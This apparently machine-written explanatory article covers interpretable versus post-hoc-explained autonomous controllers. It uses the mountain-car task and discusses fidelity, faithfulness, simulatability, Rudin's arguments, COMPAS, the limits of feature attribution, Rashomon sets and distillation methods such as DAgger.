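# Simplifying a complex autonomous system after training, or building it interpretable from the start

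## Three ways to make an autonomous system understandable

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses a sequence of actions without a person approving each one. Examples include warehouse robots, self-driving cars and software agents that carry out tasks on a computer. Engineers used to write the rules for these systems by hand, but now they often use a learning algorithm, which adjusts the numbers inside a model until the system's behaviour scores well. This can produce a controller that works but that nobody understands, including the people who trained it.

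People who supervise an autonomous system, or who answer for it after an accident, need some account of what it will do and why. Designers can train a complex model and simplify it afterward, or they can restrict the model from the start to a form people can read. Researchers have argued over this choice for about a decade, and part of the difficulty is that "simplifying it after training" can mean two different things. The complex model may keep controlling the system while the simple version only describes its behavior, or the simple version may replace the complex model.

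### A car in a valley

Andrew Moore described the task in his doctoral thesis in 1990, and students of machine learning still meet it early on. A car sits at the bottom of a valley and has to reach the top of the hill on the right. At each time step the controller receives two numbers: the car's position, between −1.2 and 0.6, and its velocity, between −0.07 and 0.07, where a negative value means leftward motion. It returns one of three actions: push left, coast or push right. Gymnasium's *Mountain Car*, a page in the documentation of a library of test problems, gives the equations of motion:

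- new velocity = velocity + push − 0.0025 × cos(3 × position)
- new position = position + new velocity

The engine changes the car's velocity by −0.001, 0 or +0.001 at each step. At position 0, where the right-hand slope is steepest, gravity reduces the velocity by 0.0025 per step, more than the engine can add. A car that starts from rest and always pushes right therefore rolls back down. It has to climb part of the left slope first and rock back and forth until it has enough speed.

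A system's policy, which engineers also call the controller, is the rule it uses to turn observations into actions. The designer assigns a reward to each step, and a learning algorithm looks for a policy that increases the return, which is the sum of the rewards over one attempt, or episode. OCaml's *package fehu*, which reimplements the task, gives a reward of −1 per step until the car reaches position 0.5, and cuts the episode off after 200 steps. A return of −110 means that the car took 110 steps to reach that position.

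Most current controllers of this kind are neural networks. A neural network passes its inputs through several layers of multiplications and additions, with a simple nonlinear operation between layers. One downloadable mountain-car controller, Hugging Face's *DQN Agent playing MountainCar-v0*, has two such layers of 256 units each and about 67,000 adjustable numbers. The documentation of sb3-contrib, a library of learning algorithms, lists a return of about −107 for DQN, the algorithm used to train this controller, on the same task. Between its two inputs and three outputs, the network computes 512 intermediate quantities for every push, which are its internal representation. These quantities result from training the network to increase its return, and nobody assigned them a meaning.

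Nine numbers can do a similar job. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, print a linear policy for the mountain car that computes one score per action. With *x* for position and *v* for velocity, the scores are:

- push left: 0.969*x* − 30.830*v* + 0.575
- coast: −0.205*x* + 22.592*v* − 0.630
- push right: −0.763*x* + 8.237*v* + 0.054

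The car takes the action with the highest score. At position −0.5 and velocity 0.01 (moving right), the scores for left, coast and right are about −0.22, −0.30 and 0.52, so the car pushes right. At the same position but with velocity −0.01 (moving left), the scores are about 0.40, −0.75 and 0.35, so it pushes left.

That looks like a rule one could state in a sentence: push in the direction of motion. The engine then adds energy to the swing at every step, much as a child does on a playground swing. A decision tree, a model that sorts each input through a series of yes-or-no tests until it reaches an answer, can express the rule with a single test. If the velocity is below zero, the engine pushes left; otherwise, it pushes right.

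The linear policy differs slightly from the tree. At position −0.5, its scores for left and right are equal at a velocity of about −0.009, so a car drifting left more slowly than that already pushes right. At −1.0, further up the left slope, the scores are equal at about −0.031. The linear policy therefore starts pushing right before the car has stopped moving left, and it does so at a higher speed the further the car has climbed. It also coasts in some states where the car is already moving fast to the right, such as position 0.3 and velocity 0.04. Readers can work all this out from the policy's nine printed numbers, but that takes some algebra, whereas anyone can understand the tree at a glance.

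### Which model acts

When most people speak of explainable AI, they have in mind post-hoc explanation, in which the neural network drives the car and its supervisor also receives a simplified account, such as the sentence about pushing the way the car moves. The explanation can also be a similar past case or a picture that highlights the inputs that mattered most. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, describes a version that Krening and colleagues built for a reinforcement learner, a system that learns by trial and error to collect reward. They trained a separate model on explanations from human players to translate the learner's state into a verbal account of its strategy. The sentences therefore resemble a player's reasons, but Lipton warns that they may not describe the learner's decisions. The advantage of post-hoc explanation is that it leaves the network unchanged,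 so the car drives as well as before.

Distillation also starts with a complex model that has already been trained, and trains a simple model to imitate it. An engineer lets the network drive, records the position, the velocity and the network's action at each step, and fits a decision tree or a linear formula to the records. If the engineer then switches the network off and lets the tree drive, the tree is a distilled replacement. Kohler and colleagues made their simple policies this way, from neural networks that other people had already trained.

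A learning algorithm can also skip the network and search directly among small trees, or among sets of nine numbers, keeping whatever raises the return. A directly trained simple model then controls the car.

| Arrangement | What drives the car | Where the simple model comes from | What happens if it differs from the complex model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc explanation | The complex model | Someone fits it to the complex model, or to human accounts | The supervisor holds a false belief about the car |
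| Distilled replacement | The simple model | Someone fits it to the complex model | The car drives differently, perhaps worse |
| Directly trained simple model | The simple model | A learning algorithm finds it from the reward | There is no complex model to differ from |

The last column matters most. Suppose a car at position −0.5 is drifting left at 0.005, and the linear policy stands in for the complex model. If the linear policy drives and the supervisor has only the one-line rule as an explanation, the supervisor expects the car to push left, but it pushes right without warning. If the one-line rule drives instead, the car pushes left, as anyone who has read the rule would predict. The rule is still an imperfect copy, but the imperfection is now a difference in driving, which engineers can measure by running the car and adding up the return.

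A distilled replacement is made post hoc, by training a simple model to imitate a complex one that has already been trained, and it can pick up the complex model's mistakes along with its skill. The simple model that then drives the car is inherently interpretable, meaning that its designers have restricted its form so that people can read the computation that produces its output. A reader of the finished tree could not tell whether it came from distillation or from a direct search, and the difference would not matter for predicting what the car will do.

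The usual two-way division does not fit the case where a simpler model replaces the complex one it was derived from. Weld (2018), in *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, separates inherently interpretable models from inscrutable models that someone maps to a simpler, explanatory one, and adds that this second kind of explanation "inherently differs from the way the AI system actually operates". That is true while the inscrutable model is operating, but not once the simple model replaces it, even though the mapping may be the same in both cases.

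The distinction also blurs for models built to be interpretable. Sokol and Vogt (2023), in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*, consider a decision tree that has grown too large to understand. An algorithm can extract a short rule from it that covers the decision at hand. The rule is post hoc in the ordinary sense, because the algorithm produces it after training, but it is true of the tree because it comes directly from the tree's structure. Sokol and Vogt conclude that an explanation's source matters more than when it is produced. An explanation drawn from the model that acts carries a guarantee that one drawn from a separate model lacks. For the same reason, this section sorts the three arrangements by what drives the car.

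### Fidelity, faithfulness and simulatability

Fidelity measures how often, or how closely, the simple version gives the same output as the complex one. If every combination of velocity and position short of the goal counts equally, the one-line rule and the linear policy pick the same action in roughly three quarters of cases. But a car controlled by the linear policy passes through only some of those combinations, and counting only those would give a different figure. A fidelity percentage therefore means little unless the reader knows which situations were counted.

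Even an account with perfect fidelity can misdescribe how a controller works. Suppose a supervisor is given this account of the one-line rule: "The controller remembers where the car was a moment ago, and pushes further in whichever direction it has travelled since." By the second equation of motion, velocity is the change in position over the last step, so the account predicts the right action almost every time (the exception is the instant the car hits the left-hand wall and stops). But the account is false, because the controller has no memory and reads only the current velocity. If the velocity sensor jams at +0.02, the controller will push right forever and the car will never get out of the valley, while a supervisor relying on the account will expect the car to keep rocking.

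This account lacks faithfulness. An explanation is faithful if it describes the computation the model performs, as well as matching its outputs. Rudin (2018) makes the same distinction in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, noting that an explanation can behave almost identically to a model while using completely different features. An overseer can check fidelity by comparing outputs, but checking faithfulness requires examining the model's internals, or at least running an experiment such as deliberately jamming the sensor. The question does not arise in the same form for a distilled replacement or a directly trained simple model, because people can read the model that computes the action.

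Lipton's strictest criterion for a readable model is simulatability, which means that a person should be able to take the input and the model's parameters and step through every calculation that leads to the output in reasonable time. The linear policy requires six multiplications, six additions and a comparison of three scores, which take about a minute with a pocket calculator. The network with 67,000 numbers requires about that many multiplications for a single push, and at ten seconds each they would take a person nearly eight days without a break. Lipton grants that "reasonable" is subjective, but he thinks human capacity is so limited that the ambiguity spans only a few orders of magnitude.

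He also notices that the criterion can refer to either the work it takes to follow a single decision or the amount there is to read in the whole model. The two go together in the linear policy and the network, because every number enters into every decision. But a balanced tree with 1,023 tests uses only ten of them for any one answer, so following a decision is easy even though reading the whole tree takes hours. Such a tree suits an investigator who wants to know why the car pushed left at a given moment, but an inspector who has to rule out that it ever pushes left near the summit may have to read much more of it.

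Lipton concludes from this that linear models, rule lists and decision trees are not inherently interpretable. A deep enough tree can be harder to understand than a compact neural network. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still uses the definition to classify models, and limits the depth of its ordinary decision trees to keep them simulatable.

Weld prefers a weaker test, under which a model is intelligible to the degree that a person can predict how changing an input will change the output. Anyone who can simulate a model can make these predictions, but some models that are far too big to simulate also pass the test. For example, a linear model with thousands of terms passes because the weight on each term shows how the output changes when that term changes.

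Both tests depend on the inputs meaning something to the reader, as position and velocity do. If the mountain-car controller received a camera image instead, a formula over thousands of pixel values would be hard to read even if it were linear. A network would have to learn to compute something like position and velocity from the image, and these quantities would be unlabelled in its internal representation. The reader's background matters as well. Sokol and Vogt cite a study by Bell and colleagues in which people who were shown a drawing of a whole decision tree tended to name the feature in its topmost test as the most important one, which is not necessarily correct.

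### How the dispute began

The debate over the two approaches took shape between 2016 and 2018. In his essay, presented at a workshop in the summer of 2016, Lipton complained that researchers called models interpretable without defining the term. That August, the US Department of Defense's research agency, DARPA, issued a call for proposals titled *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016). According to the call, early AI systems reasoned over symbols that people could more or less read, and could print a trace of their steps, but proved too brittle for the real world. Learned models worked better but were harder to explain because they built "their own internal representations". DARPA saw "an inherent tension" between performance and explainability. It proposed to fund deep networks that learn more explainable features, models that are interpretable outright, and "model induction",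 which probes any model as a black box and infers a simple approximation of it. The plan included control from the start, since one of its two challenge areas was learning decision policies for a simulated autonomous system. Work began in May 2017 with eleven development teams, according to Gunning and Aha in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*. The following year, Rudin called on the field to stop explaining black boxes where the stakes are high and to build interpretable models instead. She also criticized DARPA's graph of the supposed trade-off for having no data behind it.

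Rudin's examples come mostly from parole, medicine, credit and power grid maintenance, where a model makes a prediction from a table of records and a person decides what to do with it. Lipton also largely set reinforcement learning aside. A controller's actions, by contrast, help determine what it observes next. Two policies that choose different actions at one moment, when the car is drifting slowly left, may have it on opposite slopes twenty steps later.

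## Theory: what simplification loses and when a simple model is enough

### Why a simplified account goes wrong somewhere

Rudin's central argument against post-hoc explanation is that explanations "must be wrong". If an explanation computed the same thing as a complex model in every case, it would be equal to the model, and nobody would need the original. As long as people do need the original, the explanation must differ from it for some inputs.

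Rudin gives the example of an explanation that agrees with the original model 90% of the time. It is wrong in one case out of ten, and the reader usually cannot tell which. Rudin infers that people cannot trust the explanation, and therefore cannot trust the model either. The second inference is weaker, because a supervisor may have other grounds for trusting a controller, such as thousands of hours of driving without an accident. But the explanation won't help the supervisor decide whether the controller's current action is a mistake.

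Sometimes a network is needlessly complicated, and a small tree matches it in every situation that matters. Rudin's argument then favours replacing the network with the distilled tree, because the owner loses nothing by switching the network off.

### Agreement over a hundred steps

Rudin's argument concerns single decisions, but a supervisor who wants to know where a robot will be in a minute needs the explanation to be right at every step until then. If the explanation matches the controller with probability *p* at each step, and the steps are independent, it matches throughout *n* steps with probability *p*ⁿ. For 100 steps, slightly fewer than the mountain car needs to get out of its valley:

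- 90% agreement per step gives about a 0.003% chance of matching throughout
- 99% agreement gives about 37%
- 99.9% agreement gives about 90%

The steps are rarely independent, though. A car's state changes little from one moment to the next, so an explanation that is wrong now will probably still be wrong a moment later. If all the errors fell in a tenth of the episodes, an explanation with 90% agreement would match the other nine tenths completely. If the errors were spread evenly, at ten per episode, it would never match an entire episode. An average of 90% per step can therefore mean that anywhere from 0% to 90% of episodes match, and an average of 99% that anywhere from 0% to 99% do. Finding the actual share for a given explanation requires counting the episodes it matches completely.

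Independence also fails differently depending on which model acts. Under post-hoc explanation, the complex model drives the car, so a wrong prediction at step 30 doesn't affect where the car is at step 31, and the supervisor can observe the car and predict afresh. A distilled replacement drives the car itself, and one wrong action can take it into states that the complex model would never have visited. Nobody has measured how often the two models agree in those states, and they may agree much less often there. Theorists of imitation learning have derived bounds on how fast such errors build up. One remedy, which Kohler and colleagues used for some of their simple policies, is to collect the states that the simple policy itself reaches, label them with the complex model's actions and retrain the simple policy.

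A replacement can also disagree with the original without harm. A car that coasts for one step where the network would have pushed may reach the hilltop at the same time or a step later. The 0.003% figure therefore measures how well a supervisor could predict the exact sequence of actions, not how well a replacement would drive.

### COMPAS: the right output for the wrong reason

Rudin's main example of high fidelity without faithfulness involves COMPAS, a proprietary scoring system that American judges use in bail and parole decisions to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores. The model depended on race even after accounting for age and criminal history, and ProPublica accused COMPAS of depending on race too.

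Rudin thinks this does not follow. Age and criminal history correlate with race in all the data sets she has worked with, so a model that does not use race as an input can still produce scores that differ by race. COMPAS also appears to be nonlinear in its inputs. A linear model cannot fit a nonlinear dependence on age, so it may use race to make up the difference. It would then reproduce the scores fairly well, but its explanation would be "because this person is black", although the original model contains no such step.

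The example has limits. COMPAS is secret, so Rudin can say only that it may not depend on race beyond these correlations. According to its documentation, COMPAS would be interpretable if its owner published it. It is opaque because it is a trade secret, whereas a neural network remains opaque even to people who have every number in it.

The mechanism still applies to controllers, because their inputs are often correlated. A delivery robot might brake on wet floors in a building where the floor is usually wet only beside the loading dock. The explanation "it brakes near the loading dock" would predict the robot's behaviour well until the floor got wet somewhere else, such as in a mopped corridor.

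### Explanations that are true but partial

Rules extracted from a large tree are true of the tree. Sokol and Vogt give examples of post-hoc explanations that are just as true of models nobody can read. One is the counterfactual explanation, which names a change to the input that would change the output. For the linear mountain-car policy, it might read: "At position −0.5 and velocity −0.01 the car pushes left, but at velocity 0.01 it would have pushed right." Anyone can confirm this by running the policy on both inputs. Another is a plot of the model's output as one input varies and the others stay fixed, which is true of the model because every point on the curve is one of the model's outputs.

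Such explanations are faithful if they use the same inputs as the model and come from its own structure or its actual outputs. Rudin's argument does not apply to them because they are not meant to cover every case. A single counterfactual can be true, but it is not enough to drive the car, so the network is still needed.

However, a partial explanation does not extend to other cases. A supervisor who knows what would have changed one action learns little about the next. Rudin similarly objects that the smallest change that would reverse a decision can differ from person to person. She adds that a counterfactual gives a judge no way to weigh facts outside the database, such as an unusually serious crime.

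Sokol and Vogt also point out that a transparent model can still be incomprehensible, which weakens the case for always building simple models. An example is a linear model with few terms whose inputs are embeddings, which are numbers that another learned model has computed from the raw data. Sokol and Vogt argue that people understand a transparent model by reasoning about what it shows, using what they already know. Both they and Rudin cite the psychological finding that people can hold about seven items in mind at once. Sokol and Vogt add that practice lets people group items into larger chunks, so an engineer who reads decision trees every week can probably follow one that a newcomer could not.

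### How hard it is to compute a true explanation

A true partial explanation is useful only if someone can find it, which is much easier for some kinds of model than for others. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares models by how much computation it takes to answer certain questions about a single decision. It considers models that take yes-or-no inputs and give a yes-or-no answer.

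If a warehouse robot that uses 60 yes-or-no sensors to decide whether to stop has stopped, its supervisor may want to know the smallest number of readings that would have to change for it to go on. If the controller is a decision tree, a program can count, for each leaf labelled "go", the tests on the path to it that would have to come out differently, and report the smallest count. If the controller is a linear formula with a threshold, the program can flip the readings one at a time, starting with the one that most strongly favours stopping, until the decision changes. Both procedures are quick even for large models.

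Neither shortcut works for a neural network. The program could try every combination of readings, but 60 sensors have about 10¹⁸ combinations. Barceló and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete for networks, so no method is fast for every network if P ≠ NP, a conjecture that most computer scientists believe.

They analyse three more questions. The first two concern sufficient reasons, which are sets of readings that settle the answer whatever the other readings are, such as "a person is ahead and the robot is loaded". One is to find the smallest sufficient reason, and the other is to check whether a proposed reason is sufficient. The third is how many combinations of the remaining readings would make the robot stop when some readings are fixed. If all combinations are equally likely, this count gives the probability of stopping.

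| Question about a decision | Decision tree | Linear model with threshold | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that reverses it? | Fast | Fast | Hard (NP-complete) |
| Is this a sufficient reason? | Fast | Fast | Hard (coNP-complete) |
| What is the smallest sufficient reason? | Hard (NP-complete) | Fast | Harder still (Σ₂ᵖ-complete) |
| How many combinations give "yes"? | Fast | Hard (#P-complete) | Hard (#P-complete) |

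"Fast" means that the time grows polynomially with the size of the model. Trees do better than networks on every row. Linear models do better than networks on three rows and have the same formal difficulty on the fourth, although an algorithm can efficiently approximate the count for a linear model but, under standard assumptions, not for a network. Trees do better than linear models on one row and worse on another, so the table doesn't rank the two overall. *Even-if Explanations* (2024) extends the comparison to statements such as "the robot would have stopped even if these readings had been different". It again finds the computation harder for networks than for linear models and a class of diagrams that includes decision trees.

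These are worst-case results, and trained networks may be easier to analyse than the hardest possible ones. The results also don't cover sensors that return continuous values. Barceló and colleagues claim to have found a formal property that matches common beliefs about what people find understandable, not to have measured what people understand. The property still matters for oversight, because an investigator with a program can get exact answers to most of these questions about a tree too large to read, but may not be able to get them about a network of similar size. The exception is the smallest sufficient reason, which is probably the explanation people would most like to have and can be too hard to compute even for a tree.

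### What feature attributions fail to tell

Many people who want to understand a network use feature attribution instead of computing exact answers. A feature attribution method gives each input feature a number meant to show how much it contributed to the output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, two of the most common methods, compare the current input with a baseline, such as the average of the training data or an input of all zeros. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that these numbers can be useless for predicting how the output would change if a feature changed, although people often use them for this purpose.

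An example with a single input shows why. Suppose a network computes a vehicle's braking force from its speed. At 10 metres per second it returns a force of 5 units, and for the baseline, a stationary vehicle, it returns 0. Both methods are "complete", meaning that the attributions add up to the difference between the present output and the baseline output. Speed is the only input, so its attribution must be 5. The attribution would be 5 even if the force peaked at 8 metres per second and fell at higher speeds, so a supervisor cannot infer from it that the vehicle will brake harder if it speeds up.

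The theorem extends this to models with many inputs. Besides completeness, it requires linearity, which means that if a model is a sum of separate effects, one per input, each input's attribution depends only on its own effect. Suppose a supervisor must decide from the attribution whether the force rises or falls near the current speed. The supervisor has some probability of correctly reporting a rise for the rising model where they do worst, and some probability of correctly reporting a fall for the falling model where they do worst. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that no way of reading the attributions can guarantee that these two probabilities add up to more than 1, the same total as tossing a coin (0.5 + 0.5).

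The proof needs two assumptions. First, the input must vary continuously around its present value, and part of the baseline must lie outside the range the question is about. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough to include models that behave in any chosen way near the present input and follow straight-line pieces elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks of reasonable size meet this second assumption. The proof keeps the behaviour near the present input fixed and changes the model farther away to give the attribution any chosen value. Linear models cannot be changed in this way, and the common methods describe them correctly, so attribution is most dependable for models that people could have read without it.

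A theorem about the worst model in a class may not apply to networks trained on real data, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard data sets, five of tables and three of images. They used the attributions to judge whether raising or lowering an input would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all, then checked the answers by varying the inputs directly. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the given input sometimes did much better on the tables, but were also close to guessing on the images.

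Bilodeau and colleagues suggest answering the question directly by running the model on many altered inputs. In one of their examples, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect whether a 5% change across ten inputs moves the output by more than 1%. The test never gives a false positive and detects over 90% of real cases, provided that the output cannot change faster than the input. For the mountain-car network, which has 67,000 parameters, 20,000 runs require about 1.3 billion multiplications, which take a laptop roughly a second. But the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs that vary together, so the method is not feasible for all the pixels of a camera image.

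### Does an accurate simple model exist?

All of these difficulties disappear if a readable model performs as well as the network, because the readable model can then do the job itself. DARPA assumed that readable models would usually perform worse. Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability *necessarily* conflict, though she limits her claim mainly to structured data with meaningful features, such as a table whose columns record age, income or number of past offences. She writes that on such data, deep networks and much simpler classifiers often show no significant difference in performance once the data is well prepared.

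Her best-known example is a competitor to COMPAS. An algorithm called CORELS, working on records from Broward County in Florida, produced this complete model:

- if the person is 18 to 20 and male, predict an arrest within two years
- otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, predict an arrest
- otherwise, if the person has more than three priors, predict an arrest
- otherwise, predict no arrest

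COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, yet Rudin reports that both models have similar rates of true and false positives and negatives on these records. Using more factors also creates more chances for data-entry errors. If clerks mistype 1% of the entries, more than half of the COMPAS questionnaires will contain at least one mistake, for the same reason that a long run of matching steps is unlikely.

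CORELS looks for the rule list that minimises the share of wrong predictions plus a penalty, λ, for every rule. With λ at 0.01, a rule is worth including only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. Searching every possible list would take far too long, so the algorithm uses mathematical results to rule out large groups of lists at once. It found the best list for the Broward County data and proved it optimal in under a minute.

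Matching COMPAS is weak evidence that a simple model is enough, since experts designed COMPAS by hand and no learning algorithm tuned it. Rudin also cites better evidence from studies in which standard machine learning methods predicted rearrest about as well as interpretable ones. When her team predicted failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms they tried differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed data set. The team gained more from reading the models, which revealed errors in the data that they corrected before training again. In a 2018 credit-scoring contest, the organisers asked entrants to build a black box and explain it. Rudin and her colleagues instead entered an additive model, whose output is a sum of separate effects, and it performed as well as the black boxes and won a prize. Rudin grants that some application may need a black box, but says she has not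 found one in high-stakes work.

*An Empirical Comparison of Interpretable Models to Post-Hoc Explanations* (2023) tests her advice more directly. Researchers at Johannes Kepler University in Linz trained a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees, on several data sets on topics such as income, credit and rearrest. They then used a program called GLocalX to build rules from explanations of the forest's decisions, and a much older program, JRip, to learn rules from the original data without using the forest. The two sets of rules were close in both accuracy and fidelity (how well they imitated the forest), with a slight advantage for JRip, although one would expect GLocalX to imitate the forest better.

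JRip had an advantage because it learned from 80% of each data set, while GLocalX built its rules from a separate 20% that the forest had labelled. On the income data, GLocalX's rules were also shorter. Because the experiment compares two sets of rules, it is better evidence about the value of post-hoc rules than about how much accuracy a user loses by not using the forest. Still, if rules learned independently predict the forest's answers as well as rules meant to explain it, then the fidelity of the explanatory rules is poor evidence that they show how the forest works. JRip and GLocalX produced very different rules from the same income data.

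### The Rashomon set

The statistician Leo Breiman named this situation after *Rashomon*, Kurosawa's film in which four characters give conflicting accounts of the same crimes. Many different models can describe the same data about equally well. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, use this to explain why simple models so often do well. Let *L*(*f*) be the average error of a model *f* on the training data, and let *f*\* be the model with the lowest error in some class *F*. The Rashomon set contains every model within a margin θ of the best:

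*R*(*F*, θ) = { *f* in *F* : *L*(*f*) ≤ *L*(*f*\*) + θ }

If the best model errs in 10% of cases and θ is one percentage point, the set contains every model in the class that errs in at most 11%. Semenova and colleagues argue that when the set is large, it is reasonable to expect some of its models to have other desirable properties, such as being short enough to read.

The argument also needs simple models to be spread widely enough through the class, because a large Rashomon set could otherwise consist entirely of complicated models. Suppose that every complex model has a simple one within a certain distance, and that the Rashomon set contains a ball whose radius is that distance. The complex model at its centre then has a simple neighbour inside the ball, and that neighbour is nearly as accurate as the best model. Semenova and colleagues take assumptions from approximation theory, the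 study of how well one class of functions can stand in for another, and prove that a simpler model exists when those assumptions hold.

Measuring the set directly is usually impractical, so they suggest a quick test that runs several unrelated learning algorithms on the same data. If the algorithms all perform about equally well, the set is probably large and a search for a readable model is likely to succeed. The test is useful because the search can take a lot of computation. Finding the best sparse tree or rule list is NP-hard in general, and although CORELS succeeded quickly on one county's records, it may not do so elsewhere.

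Semenova and colleagues also tested gradually more complex models on 52 public data sets, for instance by letting decision trees grow deeper. On every data set, the error fell at first and then levelled off. Past that point, extra complexity enlarged the class of possible models without noticeably improving the best one. They found that this turning point was often a good place to stop adding complexity.

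However, a large Rashomon set makes post-hoc explanations less reliable. If two inputs are strongly correlated, one good model may rely mainly on the first and another on the second. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of inputs by importance can then be faithful to the model, stable across equally good models, and complete at once. So retraining a controller on slightly different data may reverse its explanation even though its behaviour hardly changes.

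### An optimal and shallow tree for any maze

The Rashomon argument has a counterpart in control, where several policies often earn exactly the same return. A robot that has to go three squares north and two squares east across an open floor has ten shortest routes. Some are easier to describe, and a designer can pick the easiest.

Mansour, Moshkovitz and Rudin (2022), in *There is no Accuracy-Interpretability Tradeoff in Reinforcement Learning for Mazes*, study mazes on a *d*-dimensional grid with *k* box-shaped obstacles whose sides run parallel to the axes. They prove that every such maze has a decision tree that gives the shortest route from every starting point and whose depth grows no faster than log *k* + 2ᵈ. In two or three dimensions the second term is a small constant, so doubling the number of obstacles adds only a few tests to each decision.

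In two dimensions, the construction extends the sides of every obstacle into lines across the floor and draws two more lines through the goal. The lines divide the floor into rectangles, each either free of obstacles or filled by one. Mansour and colleagues show that there is always a shortest route that goes first to a corner of the robot's current rectangle and then from corner to corner until it reaches the goal. A standard route-finding algorithm can compute the distance from each corner to the goal in advance. To choose an action, the tree finds the robot's rectangle by repeatedly halving the list of vertical lines and then the list of horizontal ones. It then compares the total distance to the goal through each of the rectangle's four corners.

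With 100 obstacles there are up to 201 lines in each direction. Eight tests find which two vertical lines the robot is between, eight more do the same for the horizontal lines, and a few further comparisons choose a corner. An investigator could therefore follow any single decision in a couple of minutes. But the lines divide the floor into about 40,000 rectangles, and the tree needs a separate branch for each one the robot can enter, so reading the whole tree would take weeks.

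Kohler and colleagues object that Mansour and colleagues take the readability of their tree for granted. The tree is oblique, so a test may combine several coordinates in a formula instead of comparing a single coordinate with a number. Kohler and colleagues cite user studies in which people found ordinary decision trees easier to understand than models built on equations, and they ask how anyone can be sure that a small oblique tree is interpretable. In two dimensions, though, most of the tests on any path are ordinary ones, such as whether the robot is east of a certain line, and the formulas appear only at the end, where the tree compares distances. The number of branches seems the more serious problem, and Mansour and colleagues measure complexity by depth, which does not reflect it. Their theorem shows that an optimal policy can have short decision paths, but not that a person could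 check the whole policy.

The theorem also assumes a fairly easy control problem, in which the robot knows its exact position, has no momentum, and either moves one square as intended or, in one variant, sometimes stays where it is. The mountain car doesn't meet these conditions, because its engine changes its velocity and not its position. The depth limit also becomes loose in higher dimensions, since 2ᵈ is 128 for an arm with seven joints. Mansour and colleagues name Go, chess and Atari games as tasks for which researchers had found strong uninterpretable policies but no interpretable ones. They leave open whether interpretable policies exist for these tasks.

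### From tables to cameras

Rudin's evidence comes mainly from tabular data and may not carry over to a robot that steers by camera. People can understand a short rule about age and prior offences because people chose what each column records. Pixels have no such chosen meaning, so a short rule about the brightness of three of them would not be readable. A robot using that rule would also steer badly, since the same obstacle covers different pixels whenever the robot turns. Rudin agrees that sparsity makes no sense for pixels and that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision.

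The outcomes also differ in how predictable they are. Whether a person is arrested within two years depends on many things that no court record contains, so all models soon reach a similar limit on accuracy, and even a three-rule list can reach it. A few thousand records are also too few to distinguish models that differ only slightly. By contrast, a controller that trains in a simulator can collect as much experience as its designers' budget allows, and in many tasks the best action depends almost entirely on the state. Small differences between policies then affect the return measurably, especially when early mistakes lead to later ones. Control tasks can also have many equally good policies, because different routes can earn the same return, but the success of simple models on credit records doesn't show that any of these policies is readable.

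For images, Rudin proposes restricting part of the network. She describes work by Chen, Li and colleagues, who added a final layer that compares parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures. It might classify a bird as a clay-coloured sparrow because its head resembles one sparrow's head and its throat resembles another's. The classification is a weighted sum of these similarities, so the comparisons a user sees are the ones that produced the answer. Rudin reports that these networks are about as accurate as the ones they were built from. But the layers underneath, which determine what counts as similar, are still an ordinary deep network. A user can see that the model matched two heads, but not whether it matched them by their shape, their colour or the leaves behind them.

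Researchers who want small trees for control often avoid the problem by changing the input. Kohler and colleagues, for example, gave their Atari policies a list of the objects on the screen instead of the raw pixels. A tree can then test whether the ball is to the left of the paddle, which anyone can follow. A robot in a real building needs another model, usually a neural network, to produce such a list from the camera image. If that model mistakes a person for a shadow, the tree will apply its readable rule to incorrect information.

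## Simulation experiments: turning a trained neural controller into a simple one

### Copying a teacher

Engineers usually distil controllers in a simulator, where they can run the trained network as often as they like and crashes do no damage. They call the network the teacher and the simple model that imitates it the student. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, fits the student to records of the teacher's driving.

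A student trained only on records of the teacher's behaviour can make mistakes that take it into states missing from those records. If the teacher keeps a car in the centre of its lane, the records contain almost no examples of steering back from the verge. A student that drifts onto the verge may keep making mistakes until the episode ends. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, show that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the task's length.

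Let ε be the student's error rate in states the teacher visits, and *T* the number of steps in an episode. The student makes *T*ε mistakes per episode on average if it recovers from each one immediately, but up to *T*²ε if it never recovers. For 100 steps and an error rate of 0.1%, that is 0.1 or 10 mistakes per episode. The average reaches 10 when all the initial mistakes fall on the first step, so that one episode in ten goes wrong for all 100 steps. Doubling the number of steps quadruples this worst case. Many tasks allow some recovery, including the mountain car task, where the car can roll back and try again.

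### DAgger: labelling the student's own states

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". It works in rounds:

1. Let the teacher drive, record its states and actions, and fit a first student.
2. Let the student drive, and record the states it reaches.
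3. Run the teacher on each of those states to find out what it would have done there, and add the answers to the records.
4. Fit a new student to all the records so far, and return to step 2.

After a set number of rounds, the engineer keeps the best student. The records now include situations on the verge, because earlier students ended up there. Step 3 is tedious for a human driver, who has to label thousands of situations, but a neural network can do it in seconds. According to *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018), a survey of the field, DAgger needs much less training data than plain copying to perform satisfactorily, and often produces a better student however much data there is.

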